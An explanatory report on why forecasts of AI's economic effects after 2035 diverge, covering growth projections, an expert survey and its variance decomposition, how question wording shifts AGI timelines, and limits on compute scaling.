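# Key uncertainties in AI forecasts for the period after 2035

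## What do forecasts for the years after 2035 predict?

Published forecasts of what AI will be able to do after 2035, and of how it will change output and work, differ enormously. Near the low end, AI makes the American economy a few percent larger in 2075 than it would otherwise be. Near the high end, world output grows by 30% or more a year, fast enough to double in under three years. For comparison, the American economy has lately grown by a little over 2% a year.

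A forecast of AI's effects after 2035 combines three claims, explicitly or implicitly: what AI will be able to do, how widely people and firms will use it, and how that use will change output and work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that economic forecasts unavoidably include forecasts of AI's capability and spread. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole forecast only about 34%. A single published number rarely shows which claim its author doubts. For example, two people may both expect AI to have little effect by 2045, one because they think the technology will stall and the other because they think hospitals and courts will keep out even capable AI.

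Capability here means what an AI system can do when someone tries it, whether or not it is in regular use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can. Karger and colleagues require AGI to outperform the vast majority of current workers, especially in white-collar jobs. These definitions could be met years apart, since a system might outdo most office workers at their present tasks before it could learn an unfamiliar trade.

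Automation is the use of machines to do tasks that people did before. It can be partial. For example, a bank may use software to draft its letters and still employ the letter-writer. Diffusion is the spread of a technology as more firms, households and countries adopt it and use it for more things.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Growth figures here are "real", meaning adjusted for inflation. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined. A factory's TFP rises when it produces more with the same staff and machines, so economists usually measure technical progress by TFP growth. TFP in the United States has recently grown by about 1% a year.

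Explosive growth means world output growing about ten times faster than in recent decades. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) counts growth as explosive when world output in a year exceeds 130% of its highest previous level. The comparison is with the previous peak so that a rebound from a disaster doesn't count.

### The published range

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) projects that economic growth will average 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. The CBO expects growth to slow gradually to 1.5% by 2056, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Seven Key Takeaways from the Congressional Budget Office's February 25, 2026 Projection* (2026). The projections include only a small productivity boost from AI, 0.1 percentage points for 2026 to 2036, according to *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* from the American Enterprise Institute,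 a think tank.

*The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056*, by a university group called the Penn Wharton Budget Model (2026), projects a steeper decline in economic growth, to an average of 1.3% a year over 2047–2056. The group attributes this mostly to an aging population. As a smaller share of adults works, employment growth falls from 0.39% a year in the coming decade to 0.12% in the last one. Nearly all remaining economic growth then has to come from productivity, which AI might affect.

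*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), also for Penn Wharton, estimates how much AI might add to that growth. Generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) could do at least half of the work in tasks that account for about 40% of American labor income. Arnon assumes that automation will pay for itself in only 23% of this work, and multiplies the two shares to estimate that AI will affect just under 10% of GDP. He projects that this share will rise to around 15% over two decades, as exposed industries grow faster than others and more tasks become worth automating.

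Arnon then estimates how much labor AI saves on the affected work. Trials of AI tools have found gains of about 10% to 55%, and he assumes an average labor saving of 25% at first, which he expects to reach 40% over the coming decades. For work that makes up 15% of GDP, a 40% saving would equal 6% of GDP, but the final effect must be smaller because labor is only part of a task's cost. He bases the timing on personal computers, the internet and cloud computing, each of which 40 to 50% of workers were using within about a decade of its launch. He projects that output will be 1.5% higher by 2035 than it would be without AI, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075.

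Arnon acknowledges that his calculation leaves out new products, new kinds of task, changes in quality, and any effect of AI on innovation. The omission of innovation matters more for later years, because forecasts of very fast growth depend on machines that do research or replace workers wholesale.

Korinek and Suh (2024) simulated an economy with AGI. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) reports that, in their work, full automation within 20 years raises growth roughly tenfold, to about 18% a year. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as at least 30% a year and tentatively gives a 30% probability that growth will reach that threshold this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Davidson is often cited for a figure of 30%, but neither number is a forecast that growth will be 30% a year.

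| Author | Date | Quantity | Horizon | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, in the summary of the Peter G. Peterson Foundation | 2026 | US GDP growth | 2056 | 1.5% a year |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 2026 | US GDP growth | 2047–2056 | 1.3% a year |
| Two long-run baselines, one from the OECD, in Karger and colleagues | 2026 | US GDP growth | 2045–2049 | 1.3% and 1.6% a year |
| Arnon | 2025 | US output compared with a path without AI | 2035, 2055, 2075 | 1.5%, nearly 3% and 3.7% higher |
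| Korinek and Suh, in the summary of Cunningham | 2024 | Output growth in a scenario of full automation | Within 20 years | About 18% a year |
| Davidson, as reported by Erdil and Besiroglu | 2021 | Probability of growth above 30% a year, given sufficiently advanced AI | This century | 30% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2023 | Probability of widespread automation followed by explosive growth | By 2100 | About 50% |

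These figures measure different things. Arnon's is a size, Korinek and Suh's is a speed, and the last two are probabilities. Davidson's probability assumes that advanced AI has already arrived, while Erdil and Besiroglu give about a 50% chance that automation and explosive growth will both occur. If they gave widespread automation an 80% chance, for example, their probability of explosive growth once it had arrived would be about 63%, roughly double Davidson's. Karger and colleagues paraphrase Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate as a 50% chance of explosive growth if labor-replacing AI exists, which is a weaker claim than the original paper's.

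A simulated result can also differ from what its author believes. Epoch AI, a research group, built a model of AI and the economy that yields 30% annual growth in world output by 2035 on its default settings. Yet Cunningham quotes the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying that he does not expect average growth of that kind in the United States over the next ten years. Lists of AI forecasts tend to omit such distinctions. For instance, AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives a range of 0.1% to 30% in added annual growth, and applies estimates for the world and for groups of countries to American GDP to show them on one chart.

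Some of the spread is nonetheless real. O'Neill and colleagues attribute most of it to a split between AI researchers, who expect AGI, and economists, most of whom do not. On their account, the low estimates describe recent models and the high ones describe future machines. This explanation fits Arnon's forecast fairly well because, although he allows for larger savings later, his list of exposed tasks comes from ratings of what GPT-4-generation systems could do. It may fit forecasters in general less well, since the survey by Karger and colleagues points to a different source of disagreement.

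### Level, growth rate and compounding

AI can make an economy larger, which economists call a level effect, or permanently increase its growth rate, which they call a growth effect. The two are hard to tell apart over a few years because a level effect also speeds up growth for a while before it falls back.

Arnon projects that AI will permanently raise output but barely change its long-run growth rate. In this projection, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to annual TFP growth in 2025 and about 0.2 points at the peak in 2032. The boost halves by the end of the 2030s because firms have already automated most of what is worth automating. The permanent boost is less than 0.04 points, and it exists only because the industries most open to AI were already improving faster than others and now make up more of the economy. An economy growing at 1.5% a year without AI would reach the output projected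 for 2075 about two and a half years later. AI Frontiers points out that, on the usual reading of history, electricity and computers also made countries permanently richer without making them grow permanently faster.

Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023), as summarized by Cunningham, compare the two effects. In their baseline, productivity grows 1.5% a year, or about a third over 20 years. A level effect of 18%, spread over the first decade, raises the 20-year gain to just under 60%. If AI also speeds up innovation enough to add one percentage point to annual growth, output nearly doubles over the same period.

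Which effect matters more depends on the forecast horizon. After 20 years, an extra percentage point of annual growth has raised output by about 22%, slightly more than the one-time gain of 18%. After 50 years, it has raised output by 63%, while the one-time gain is still 18%. Distinguishing the two effects is therefore necessary in a forecast for 2075 but not in one that looks only ten years ahead.

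Small differences in annual growth compound into large differences in output. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a median forecast of 2.5% annual growth for the late 2040s, or 3.5% if AI advances very rapidly by 2030. From 2035 to 2060, output would grow 1.9-fold at the lower rate and 2.4-fold at the higher. The one-point difference, which could be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in any single year, would leave the economy more than a quarter larger. At Korinek and Suh's 18%, output would grow about 63-fold over the same 25 years, and at 30% about 700-fold.

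The last of these numbers illustrates the growth rate and is not a forecast. Erdil and Besiroglu's test for explosive growth requires only one year above the threshold. A burst of three or four years that ended when land or energy ran short would meet it, but would make the world about three times richer rather than hundreds of times.

### Why the later years need different reasoning

Forecasts for the next few years mostly extend measured trends. Arnon's figure for 2035 draws on task ratings, trials of AI tools and surveys of workplace use. His figure for 2075 depends much more on the rise in savings from 25% to 40%, which is a judgment about technology that does not exist yet.

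Long-range forecasts cannot simply extend current trends. O'Neill and colleagues report that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, doubled every five to six months for leading models between 2010 and 2024. If it kept doubling every six months, it would reach about four million times its 2024 level by 2035. By 2050 it would reach more than four thousand trillion times that level, which no budget or power grid could support. The trend must therefore slow at some point, possibly well before 2035. A forecast for next year can usually ignore this slowdown, but a forecast for 2045 depends largely on when it comes and whether something else, such as better algorithms, makes up for it.

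Later forecasts also depend on quantities that nobody has observed. No country has had an economy in which machines did nearly all the work, so nobody knows how much the few remaining human tasks would slow the rest of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that predicting explosive growth means applying economic models outside the conditions in which they have been tested. The cautious forecasts have a similar but less visible weakness, because they assume that AI will spread and then level off as personal computers did, even though no personal computer ever took over an entire job by itself.

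Forecasting 2050 from present evidence raises several open questions, and most of them depend on earlier ones. The first is whether forecasters disagree about AI itself or about its effects. The technical questions are whether AI will keep improving when computing power grows more slowly, what general intelligence is and how much more of it could achieve, whether automated AI research would speed up progress, and when robots could do most physical work. The economic questions are how fast capable AI will spread, whether wide automation would make growth explosive, and whether people would still have paid work. The last questions are how reliable long-range forecasts are and which early observations could test them. Judging what the evidence supports and what stays open depends on all of these.

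## Do forecasters disagree about AI itself or about its effects?

Forecasts of growth in 2050 could differ because forecasters expect different AI systems, or because they expect different economic effects from the same systems. The economist Tom Cunningham thinks they mostly expect different systems. Karger and colleagues quote him as writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". They designed a survey partly to test this claim, and concluded that forecasters disagree mostly about the economic effects.

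The answer affects which evidence should change a forecast. Better measurements of AI systems would settle most of the dispute if Cunningham is right. Otherwise, two people could agree on the results of every AI test for the next ten years and still disagree about growth in 2050.

### How the survey worked

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-run questions. Most results combine the company employees and policy researchers into one group of 52 "AI experts".

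The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to underrepresented groups. Only two of the 69 economists came from the pool of Nobel laureates and other prominent economists, although a summary of the results by Karger and colleagues describes the sample as "leading economists".

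Respondents read three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and unloads dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days. Robots do the dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
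- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days and outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. The researchers also told respondents that the scenarios described AI systems' capabilities, not their adoption, since regulation or slow integration could keep capable systems out of workplaces.

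Each respondent gave a probability for each scenario, then forecast growth both unconditionally and on the assumption that each scenario had come true. For the unconditional and rapid-scenario forecasts, they also gave 10th and 90th percentile estimates. This design distinguishes respondents who doubt that capable AI will arrive from those who doubt that it would raise growth much.

### What the groups forecast

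Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%, so they thought substantial progress by 2030 more likely than not. But their median growth forecast was 2.5% a year for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, barely above the recent average of 2.4%.

| Group | Probability of rapid scenario | Growth, 2045–2049 | Growth if rapid (10th to 90th percentile) | TFP growth | TFP growth if rapid |
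|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| General public | 18.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) | 1.3% | 2.5% |

The probabilities are averages and the growth figures are medians. Each range runs from the group's median low forecast to its median high one.

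The growth forecasts for the rapid scenario are high for a rich country but have precedents. American growth averaged about 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973, and last averaged more than 3.5% over a decade in 1992–2001. No group's median forecast is close to explosive growth, although a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of at least 10% a year for the rapid scenario.

The TFP forecasts imply a similar acceleration. Economists' unconditional forecast for the late 2040s implies annual TFP growth about 0.65 percentage points above today's 1%. The spread of information technology in the late 1990s gave a boost of roughly that size for a few years. Several respondents noted that TFP would capture only part of AI's effect, because AI needs expensive data centers and power plants. Extra output from more equipment per worker raises growth without raising TFP.

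### Separating the sources of disagreement

Karger and colleagues split up the variance of the forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the mean, to find out why they differ. They first fitted a probability curve to each person's forecasts, then merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one and pooled the curves.

One can draw a growth figure at random from this pool by picking a scenario, then an economist, then a value from that economist's curve for that scenario. Figures drawn this way differ for four reasons, and the law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, gives the share of the variance that comes from each.

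| Why growth forecasts vary among economists | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Economists expect different growth in the same scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Economists give the rapid scenario different probabilities | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what AI would do to the economy. Most of the variation in the economists' forecasts comes from individual economists being unsure rather than from disagreement between them. About 98% of the disagreement in 2050 concerns growth within a given scenario, and only about 2% concerns the chance of rapid progress. The AI experts show the same pattern, with shares of 31.1% and 0.4%.

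The same method can produce the opposite result, as in the paper's example of two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% and 2.4%, respectively. Their differing probabilities account for about 11% of the variance, and their differing growth forecasts for 3%.

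The formula explains the reversal. Disagreement about the probability of rapid AI contributes an amount equal to

*variance of the probabilities across forecasters × (growth gap between scenarios)²*

The gap is more than five percentage points in the example, but among the real economists the published shares imply a gap of only about 1 point in 2030 and 1.4 points in 2050. An economist at the upper quartile gives rapid progress a 20% chance and one at the lower quartile about 7%, but with a gap of 1.4 points, that difference changes expected growth by only about 0.2 points. Economists' disagreement about AI progress therefore has little effect on their growth forecasts, largely because most of them expect even rapid progress to add little to growth. If they all expected it to add 16 points, roughly what Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation implies, the same spread of probabilities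 would produce a standard deviation of about 1.3 points in expected growth.

The disagreement within scenarios also extends beyond highly capable AI. About two-thirds of the 19.4% in 2050 comes from the merged slow and moderate scenario, and some of this may have little to do with AI. In the slow scenario, the middle half of economists' forecasts for the late 2040s ranges from 1.6% to 2.5%, which could reflect different views about aging, immigration or trade. The variance of forecasts is more than three times as large in the rapid scenario, but it contributes less to the total because economists consider that scenario unlikely.

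Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also makes the method count any effect of disagreement about the chance of slow progress as disagreement within a scenario. Economists differ widely on that chance, with the middle half of answers running from about 17% to 60%. The resulting error is probably small, because the median growth forecasts for 2030 are 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. Moving 40 percentage points of probability from slow to moderate would raise expected growth that year by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

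How the researchers handled unusual answers may matter more. They capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, which reduced the influence of anyone expecting explosive growth. They also removed people whose answers contradicted each other, such as someone who considers the rapid scenario likely and gives a very wide range of outcomes for it, but gives a narrow unconditional range across all scenarios. According to the paper's table, this removed 7% of economists' growth forecasts for 2030 and 16% of those for 2050, though the text gives 11% to 21% across all questions. People who consider rapid progress likely are more likely to fail this check, so it may have removed some of those whose forecasts depend most on AI.

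### Testing Cunningham's explanation

In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) compares published forecasts with the expectations of people inside the AI industry. He argues that most academic forecasts assume no growth in AI's capabilities. His examples include Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024).

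Acemoglu's calculation, as Cunningham summarizes it, follows much the same steps as Arnon's. Acemoglu estimates that AI can help with about 20% of the tasks in the American economy, and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He estimates that automating these tasks will save an average of 27% of their labor costs and raise total factor productivity by at most 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year. Economists at the International Monetary Fund used almost identical numbers for Europe. Korinek and Suh also treat the economy as a collection of tasks, but in their simulation the set that machines can do keeps growing until it includes every task.

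This comparison supports Cunningham and fits O'Neill and colleagues' account, because forecasts about such different machines would differ even if they used the same economics. Similarly, the first of three assumptions that AI Frontiers identifies behind the published range is which jobs AI can automate.

But the share of tasks explains only part of the gap. If Acemoglu's calculation covered all tasks instead of 4.6% of them, TFP would, by simple proportion, rise by about 15% over ten years, or 1.4% a year, which is still far below the 18% growth in Korinek and Suh's simulation. Reaching 18% requires machines to replace workers entirely instead of saving a quarter of their cost, and whether they can is mostly a question about AI. The economy must also be able to keep building more machines, and what happens as it adds them is a question about economics.

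Published forecasts also disagree about the effects of the same AI. Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's method but interpreted the evidence for each input themselves, and their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times his. That difference is small in absolute terms. The gap between Epoch AI's model and the economists in the survey is larger. By Cunningham's account, the model yields 12% annual growth in world output once machines have automated 40% of tasks, while the economists forecast 3.5% for a world in which AI surpasses people at most tasks. Slow adoption could explain some of this gap, but an economist who accepted the model would be unlikely to forecast 3.5% for the late 2040s.

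The survey allows a small version of Cunningham's comparison. Economists and AI experts gave the rapid scenario similar probabilities, 14% and 16%, but the AI experts expected growth almost two percentage points higher if it happened. This suggests the groups disagree more about AI's effects than about AI itself. The evidence is weak because only 27 respondents worked at AI companies. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may miss the industry's most extreme expectations.

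Both explanations can be right about different people. Many published estimates are low because they leave out future improvements in AI. But economists asked to assume those improvements still expected fairly modest growth, so persuading economists that AI will improve quickly would probably not bring their forecasts close to 18% or 30%.

### Capable robots and 3.5% growth

The economists' growth forecast for the rapid scenario is hard to reconcile with what the scenario describes. In that scenario, by 2030 robots can help in any home or factory, AI outperforms clerical workers and paralegals, and both cost no more than the people they could replace. Yet the economists expect the economy to be growing only one percentage point faster fifteen to twenty years later than it would be otherwise.

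Many economists gave reasons for this in their written answers. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity measurably. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one wrote. Others doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, which has no precedent. Some thought that unrest, war or loss of control over AI might cancel some of the gains. Economists also expect fewer people to work in the rapid scenario, so labor productivity would grow faster than total output. Their median forecast for labor productivity growth is 4.0% a year, about double the recent rate.

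In the rapid scenario, the median growth forecast is 3.3% for 2025–2029, before most of the new machines could have had much effect, and rises only to 3.5% for 2045–2049. Rapid progress adds 0.8 points to the unconditional forecast in the first period and 1.0 in the second. Slow diffusion would explain this pattern better if growth started low and then rose as more firms adopted the technology. Economists also don't think AI will go unused, since they expect it to assist 62% of working hours by 2050 in this scenario. Many respondents seem to have started from a familiar growth rate and added about a point, whatever the date.

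The form of the survey may have encouraged this. Respondents entered their forecasts on a screen that prominently displayed past growth rates, and Karger and colleagues suggest that people may have stayed too close to those rates. Some respondents also departed from the scenario, most often by imagining faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics than it described. Some of the economists who forecast 3.5% may therefore not have assumed that capable robots would be widespread.

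A second survey gave similar results. In February 2026, the researchers gave a shorter version to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts that answers forecasting questions every month. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. But the median forecast for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress was 4.0%, not much higher than in the main survey. This makes it less likely that the original result depended on who happened to reply. The questions could still have influenced both results, because the two groups answered similar ones.

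An experiment could help show how much the survey's design affected the forecasts. Researchers could hide the historical data from half of the respondents, and ask some of them to forecast how many robots will exist and what share of work they will do before asking about growth. If either change raised the median growth forecast for the late 2040s by several percentage points, the original figure would reflect the questionnaire more than the economists' beliefs about AI. Until someone runs such a test, the economists' reasons for expecting delay deserve more weight than the exact figure of 3.5%.

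### Dates for AGI and the effect of wording

Forecasts of AI itself also depend on wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a LEAP survey from April and May 2026 that asked about AGI. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. A footnote in the same post gives a different definition, which requires AI to beat the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

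The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying the probabilities by 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast for the experts of a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date.

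These results do not fit well with the same panel's answers about the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030. In February 2026, the median expert on the panel gave that scenario a 20% chance. A few months later, the panel's answers implied about the same chance of AGI by 2039, although AGI as defined requires no physical skill. The AGI definition is stricter in one respect, because it covers every non-physical occupation. Even so, many respondents probably chose "rapid" as the closest of three descriptions without expecting most of what it describes.

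Critics had already objected to the scenario question when the panel first answered it in 2025. One complaint was that even the slow scenario assumes considerable progress, leaving no option for stagnation. A researcher at the institute replied that respondents were choosing the scenario that matched best, so the slow one also covers slower progress. The researcher added that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

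A more serious objection was that the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The institute presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario would answer 30%, and so would someone who thinks this only slightly more likely than not. By December 2025 the institute had corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The researcher defended the question itself because it lets the institute reward accurate answers about outcomes that are otherwise hard to verify.

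Karger and colleagues treat their respondents' answers as probabilities, but they too asked which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match. If some economists instead estimated the share of the panel that would choose each scenario, those who were confident about AI but expected a divided panel would have given moderate answers, and the survey would understate disagreement about AI. Only a very large correction would change the main result, however. Doubling the spread of the probabilities would raise their share of the variance in growth forecasts from 0.3% to about 1.2%, still far below 19.4%.

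Expectations about AI's overall importance have risen. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to place AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of inventions. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is comparable to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

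An expert can, without contradiction, give a one-in-three chance to something at least as important as agriculture and still forecast growth near 3%, because importance differs from measured output. Ratings of importance can't be converted into growth forecasts. A rise of 0.2 on the scale is modest, and about three-quarters of the people who answered both times stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

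AI Impacts, a research group, has found an even larger effect of wording in its surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers. They gave a median date of 2047 when asked about machines outperforming people at every task, and 2116 when asked about machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

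If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. It may be later because a job involves more than its separate tasks, such as coordinating them and taking responsibility for the result. Or the word "occupation" may make people think of real workplaces and slow adoption, even though the question asked only what would be feasible. Either way, AI researchers give much more cautious forecasts when a question mentions jobs, as economists do when asked about growth. The 69-year difference is also far larger than the three years between LEAP's experts and superforecasters, so two published AGI dates may differ more because the questions differ than because the forecasters disagree.

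## Will AI keep improving when computing power grows more slowly?

AI companies have improved their models largely by using several times more computing power each year. They can't keep that up through the 2030s, so forecasts for the years after 2035 depend on how much progress would continue when computing power grows more slowly.

### What has driven progress

Developers can improve a model by training it with more compute, finding better algorithms, using more or better data, or letting the model compute for longer when it answers. Training compute is the easiest of these to measure. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Most of this growth came from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more computing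 power each year, and together these roughly account for the fivefold growth.

| Input | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | Since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× | Since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power per dollar of AI chips | 1.5× | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 | Epoch AI |
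| World capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | Latest year | Epoch AI |

Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a given level of performance requires, is much harder to measure. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that better algorithms cut the required compute by a factor of about 3.5 a year. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a far higher rate. The post concerns how little compute later developers need to match a level someone else has already reached, which is probably easier than reaching a new one. Its data also leave out proprietary models whose training compute outsiders can't estimate well.

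Since 2024, developers have also trained models to reason at length before answering, which takes more compute for each answer. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that all the resulting gains are as impressive as they look. In an interview, *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, he describes how a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model wrote as much text as the entire Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old can solve in minutes.

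Data has no comparable growth rate, partly because developers now use text that other models wrote and tasks that a computer can grade. *Slowdown After 2028*, another forum analysis, predicts that natural text will run short at about the same time as compute growth slows.

### What the capability measures show

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth has since sped up. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimates the current doubling time at four months, and his co-author Eli Lifland estimates four and a half.

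These tasks mostly involve software, where a program can check the answer, so the trend may not hold for work with vaguer goals. The best models are also close to the limit of what the test can measure. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. No particular horizon corresponds to AGI, either. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, treats AGI as having an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach.

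The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. But a high score doesn't guarantee useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the index.

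Both measures accelerated after 2024 without any clear acceleration in training compute, although outsiders have little data on the compute of recent closed models. New training methods probably account for much of the acceleration. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* warns that training models to act as agents could give a one-time boost, in which case progress would slow once developers had used up the easy gains.

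### Why compute cannot keep growing fivefold a year

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects leading models to reach this limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

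Frontier AI companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

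The supply of computing power depends on spending. Investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and computing power must keep quadrupling every year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold annually, even if a dollar bought 49% more computing power each year. Spending would then reach $19 trillion in 2030 and $52 trillion in 2031, the latter roughly half of current world output. This would be possible only if AI had already made the economy grow much faster.

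Investors could stop funding more computing power well before that. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. From then on, the companies would have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or use savings to keep expanding.

Electricity is a separate limit, because a company with enough money may still have to wait for a power plant. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extended past trends to project that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power. The researchers compared this to nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial facility uses, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI later estimated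 that the largest training runs in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. Developers could split a run among several sites to ease the strain on local grids, but this would not reduce the total demand for electricity.

Larger computing projects take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months, but needs one to two years to build a large data center. A new factory for advanced chips takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about a year to the time between planning and use. Investors who want to see results before paying for the next expansion must wait longer each time. The paper estimates that, with these delays, a company would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2035 instead of 2030.

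The estimate may be too pessimistic. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and Epoch AI says lead times might grow by only four months for each tenfold increase. The estimate also assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on compute was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

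Most estimates place the start of the slowdown between 2027 and the early 2030s. *Slowdown After 2028* expects it around 2027–2029. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, current trends could feasibly last until 2030. The evidence so far is inconclusive. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

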